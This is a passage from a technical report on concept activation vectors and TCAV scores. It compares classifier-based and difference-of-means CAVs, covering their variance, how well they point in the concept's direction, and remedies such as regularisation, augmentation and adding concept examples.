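These two results are compatible because cross-validation picks the penalty that gives the best accuracy, and a CAV can classify well while pointing far from the concept's true direction. ICS falls as the cosine between the CAV and the true direction falls, so the unchanged scores suggest that the penalties did not bring the CAVs much closer to it. Schrouff and colleagues still list regularisation among the ways to help in high dimensions, along with smaller layers and larger training sets. Their own trial does not support this advice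 about regularisation, although it did not test whether regularisation makes the signs of the scores more reliable.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the ridge penalty in their small income-prediction network, using three strengths spaced by a factor of four. A stronger penalty lowered the variance of the CAV, the sensitivities and the TCAV score. As they added references, the variance of the CAV fell in the same way at all three strengths.

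Shrinkage could explain part of the lower variance if Wenkmann and Garreau did not scale the CAVs to length one. In the strong-penalty formula above, doubling λ halves the vector and so quarters its variance without changing its direction. But shrinkage cannot affect the TCAV score, and the variance of that score fell too, so the penalty probably also made the CAVs' direction more repeatable. Nobody seems to have repeated this ablation in a wide convolutional layer.

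### Why a classifier can point away from the concept

Suppose one activation responds to stripes and to brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. For a photograph with brightness β, the activations are (1 + β, β) with stripes and (β, β) without. Adding stripes therefore shifts the activations by (1, 0), which is the concept direction. A classifier does better with the weights (1, −1) than with (1, 0), because subtracting the second activation from the first removes the brightness and leaves 1 with stripes and 0 without. Scaled to length one, this CAV is (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees from the concept direction.

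The error carries over to the sensitivity. If a class output depends only on brightness, its gradient is (0, 1). The true sensitivity to stripes is zero, but the classifier's CAV gives −0.71. An analyst would conclude that stripes lower the class output, when they have no effect on it.

More examples do not help here. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where δ is the true difference between their means. With more data, the CAV converges to this direction rather than to δ. Correlated noise between activations can cause this mismatch even in two dimensions.

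Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the Pattern-CAV to avoid it. An ordinary classifier predicts the label from the activations. They reverse the regression and predict each activation from the label *t*:

$$a \approx t\,h + b$$

Each entry of the best-fitting vector *h* is the covariance of the corresponding activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, *h* is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. In the example with stripes and brightness, *h* is (1, 0) if average brightness is the same in both groups.

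Pahde and colleagues also prove that rescaling an activation changes the two kinds of CAV in opposite directions. Multiplying an activation by ten also multiplies the concept's shift in it, and therefore its entry in the Pattern-CAV, by ten. The activation's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller, which keeps the prediction the same. Large differences in scale between a layer's channels can therefore distort a classifier's CAV unless the analyst normalises the activations first.

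FastCAV gives the same direction as the difference of means even when the groups differ in size, because its vector is *N*/(*n* + *N*) times that difference. Its main advantage is speed, since it computes averages instead of running an iterative optimisation. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46.4 times, which applies to computing the CAV but not the gradients. In their own comparison on the income data, the difference of means had the lowest variance for any given computing time.

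### How well mean differences work

To measure whether a CAV points the right way, Pahde and colleagues needed a known direction. They made pairs of images that differ only in the concept and took the difference between their activations as the truth. They used three datasets:

- photographs of skin lesions, with a timestamp added to 1 per cent of the melanoma images
- X-rays of children's hands, with the brightness raised in 20 per cent of the images of one age group
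- FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which a single part, such as a beak or wing of a certain shape and colour, defines each class

In VGG16, the difference of means had a higher average cosine with the true direction than the support vector machine in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, although the support vector machine separated the images better. Accuracy and direction also disagreed in the earlier results, but here the true direction is known.

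The measure suits the difference of means because it defines the ground truth as a shift in activations. δ is defined the same way throughout this report, and this definition fits the idea behind a concept sensitivity. A more serious limit is the small size of the CAVs. Pahde and colleagues match individual CAV entries to convolutional filters, which suggests that each CAV had one entry per channel, like a pooled CAV. If so, the VGG16 CAVs had only 64 to 512 entries, and the experiment provides little evidence about shallow layers with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

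They also tested TCAV scores on FunnyBirds, where the network has to use the part that defines each class. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores from the difference of means were as far from 0.5 as possible, while those from classifiers were closer. Most of the classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate on new images, so overfitting is not a good explanation for the difference. In ResNet-18, all the methods did equally well. However, the measure would not detect a CAV that reversed every sign, because it was the distance from 0.5, which is the same for scores of 0 and 1.

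In a third test, Pahde and colleagues checked whether a CAV is good enough to repair a network. They retrained networks that used the timestamp as a shortcut, adding a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV. They then put a timestamp on every test image. A network that still relies on the shortcut does badly on these images.

| Network | Accuracy without correction | Best of four classifier CAVs | Difference of means |
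|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The gain over the best classifier is large in VGG16 and small elsewhere. For band-aids, a real artefact in the skin photographs, all the CAVs gave similar accuracy. These corrections used late layers.

Difference-of-means CAVs were also more robust when Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of timestamp images or mislabelled some of them. Mislabelling has little effect on their direction because, if a share *p* of the supposed concept images are really random references, the expected shift becomes (1 − *p*)δ, which is only shorter than δ. A classifier trained to get every label right also has to fit the noise in the mislabelled images.

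However, the approach ignores noise only if the noise is unrelated to the label, so a correlated concept such as brightness stays in the CAV. A classifier can partly correct for this if the layer encodes stripes and brightness separately, because brightness then adds little once the classifier has used the stripes. So although the classifier's offsetting of other signals causes the problem in the first example, it can be useful when concepts are correlated.

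The difference of means also does not reduce sampling error. Pahde and colleagues themselves prefer classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present.

### Does the variability come from the classifier?

In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of classifier explains the variance commonly seen in TCAV scores. They compared support vector machines with the difference of means, which they call SignalCAV, usually fitting 30 CAVs per concept. They tested three convolutional networks on four image datasets and one language model on online comments.

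The difference of means gave scores with a lower standard deviation than the support vector machine in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and dataset. On average, the standard deviation fell from 0.15 to 0.07. The two exceptions were on a dataset of synthetic shapes, where the support vector machine had a slightly lower standard deviation in ResNet-50 (0.120 against 0.123) and Inception v3 (0.095 against 0.106).

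The variance curves of Wenkmann and Garreau point the same way. For the second stage of ResNet-50, their fitted curves give these totals:

| Method | 10 references | 300 references |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The sampling of images causes most of the variance with 10 references, and the methods hardly differ. With 300, most of the support vector machine's remaining variance is avoidable. The claim therefore holds best for analysts who already use many references.

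The claim is too strong as a general statement. About half of the average standard deviation remained after the switch. On melanoma images, with 70 examples per concept, it was still between 0.11 and 0.23. The layers tested also came from the ends of the networks, and the shallowest in ResNet-50 was the fifth block of stage 3.

Low variance can also come from a consistent error, so Aslam and colleagues checked that the CAVs pointed the right way. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond people and scored the concept "necktie" for the non-blond class. Over 99 per cent of the blond people in the data wear no necktie, so the researchers expected the networks to use neckties as evidence against blond hair. The difference of means gave a score of 1.00 in every run and every layer tested. The support vector machine gave 0.45 in one late layer of DenseNet-121, with a standard deviation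 of 0.34.

This result may be weaker than it looks, because the CAV itself may contain information about hair colour. The researchers compared people with and without neckties, and blond hair is rarer among those with neckties. Moving the activations along the difference of means would then make the hair look less blond, and the score would be 1.00 even if neckties had no effect on the network's output.

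For "stripes" on ImageNet, the difference of means gave ResNet-50 TCAV scores that varied less between runs than those from the support vector machine, but agreed less between layers. Agreement is one minus the average difference between a layer's TCAV scores and those of the final pooled layer. At the shallowest tested block, it was 0.24 for the difference of means and 0.44 for the support vector machine. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives a worse CAV in this case, and recommend the support vector machine for such datasets.

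### Concept examples, references and augmented copies

Adding reference examples makes a CAV more repeatable, but only new concept examples reduce the error that comes from the concept set. Adding augmented (altered) copies of the same photographs has an effect somewhere between the two.

Suppose the analyst makes *k* versions of each of *n* photographs, and the noise in any two versions of the same photograph has a correlation of ρ. The average over all of them is as precise as an average over

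$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent photographs. Ten versions of each of 100 photographs are worth 182 photographs if ρ is 0.5, and only 110 if ρ is 0.9. Unlimited copies would be worth *n*/ρ, or 200 and 111.

The correlation between a copy and its original depends on the kind of change and on the layer. A small change in brightness leaves the edges where they were, so the copy adds little. Mirroring moves every activation to the other side of the grid, so in a flattened shallow layer the copy may be nearly independent of the original. Adding the mirror image can remove accidental differences between left and right, but it counts as at most one extra photograph.

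Schrouff and colleagues augmented their examples with random flips and changes of contrast, brightness, hue and saturation. With the concept-forgetting baseline, augmentation raised the ICS contrast in most layers, especially the deeper ones. It did not consistently improve the contrast for ordinary TCAV scores.

The theory predicts a smaller gain in shallow layers, so this result does not count against dimension as the cause. Suppose augmentation has the same effect as doubling both groups from 100 to 200 examples. In the worked example, the share of the sensitivity that remains then rises from 53 to 66 per cent at 2,048 dimensions. In a very wide layer, with 400,000 dimensions, it rises only from 4 to 6 per cent, so the score stays close to zero.

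With a black-image baseline, the gain was marginal. If poor CAVs were the main reason for the low scores, the gain should have been larger here, because this version of ICS shrinks with the square of the cosine. At 2,048 dimensions, the share of the score that remains should have risen from 28 to 44 per cent. Something else probably keeps the black-image scores low, such as the average gradients along the path, which Schrouff and colleagues named as a second possible cause.

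Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 concept examples and saw little gain in stability beyond that number. But the number needed to find the true direction depends on the width of the layer. The table gives the cosine between a difference-of-means CAV and the true shift in the worked example.

| Examples per group | 256 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions | 400,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
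| 20 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

At 256 dimensions, the width of a pooled CAV at ResNet-50's first stage, the stability curve flattens after about 60 examples. At 400,000 dimensions it looks flat from the start because every cosine is close to zero. An analyst who goes from 60 to 100 photographs and sees no improvement could mistake this for convergence. Stability can also level off because the runs share concept examples and therefore share the same error.

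### What each remedy can repair

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | Reliance on the few examples nearest the boundary | Almost all the sampling error, if the noise is similar in all directions |
| Lasso or elastic net | Noise from activations that the concept does not affect | Errors for concepts spread over many activations |
| Difference of means, including FastCAV | Randomness in the fitting, and the turn away from the concept to cancel noise | Sampling error and the influence of correlated concepts |
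| More references | Variation from the choice of references | Error from the concept examples |
| Augmented copies | Accidental patterns in position, colour and brightness | The limited variety of the original photographs |
| New concept examples | Sampling error from the concept examples | Whatever tends to appear with the concept in the whole collection |

All of these remedies except the last take little effort to combine, so an analyst could use the difference of means with several thousand references and mirror images, and spend the remaining effort on collecting new concept photographs. The number needed depends on the purpose, since getting a reliable sign can take far fewer examples than estimating an accurate direction in a wide layer.
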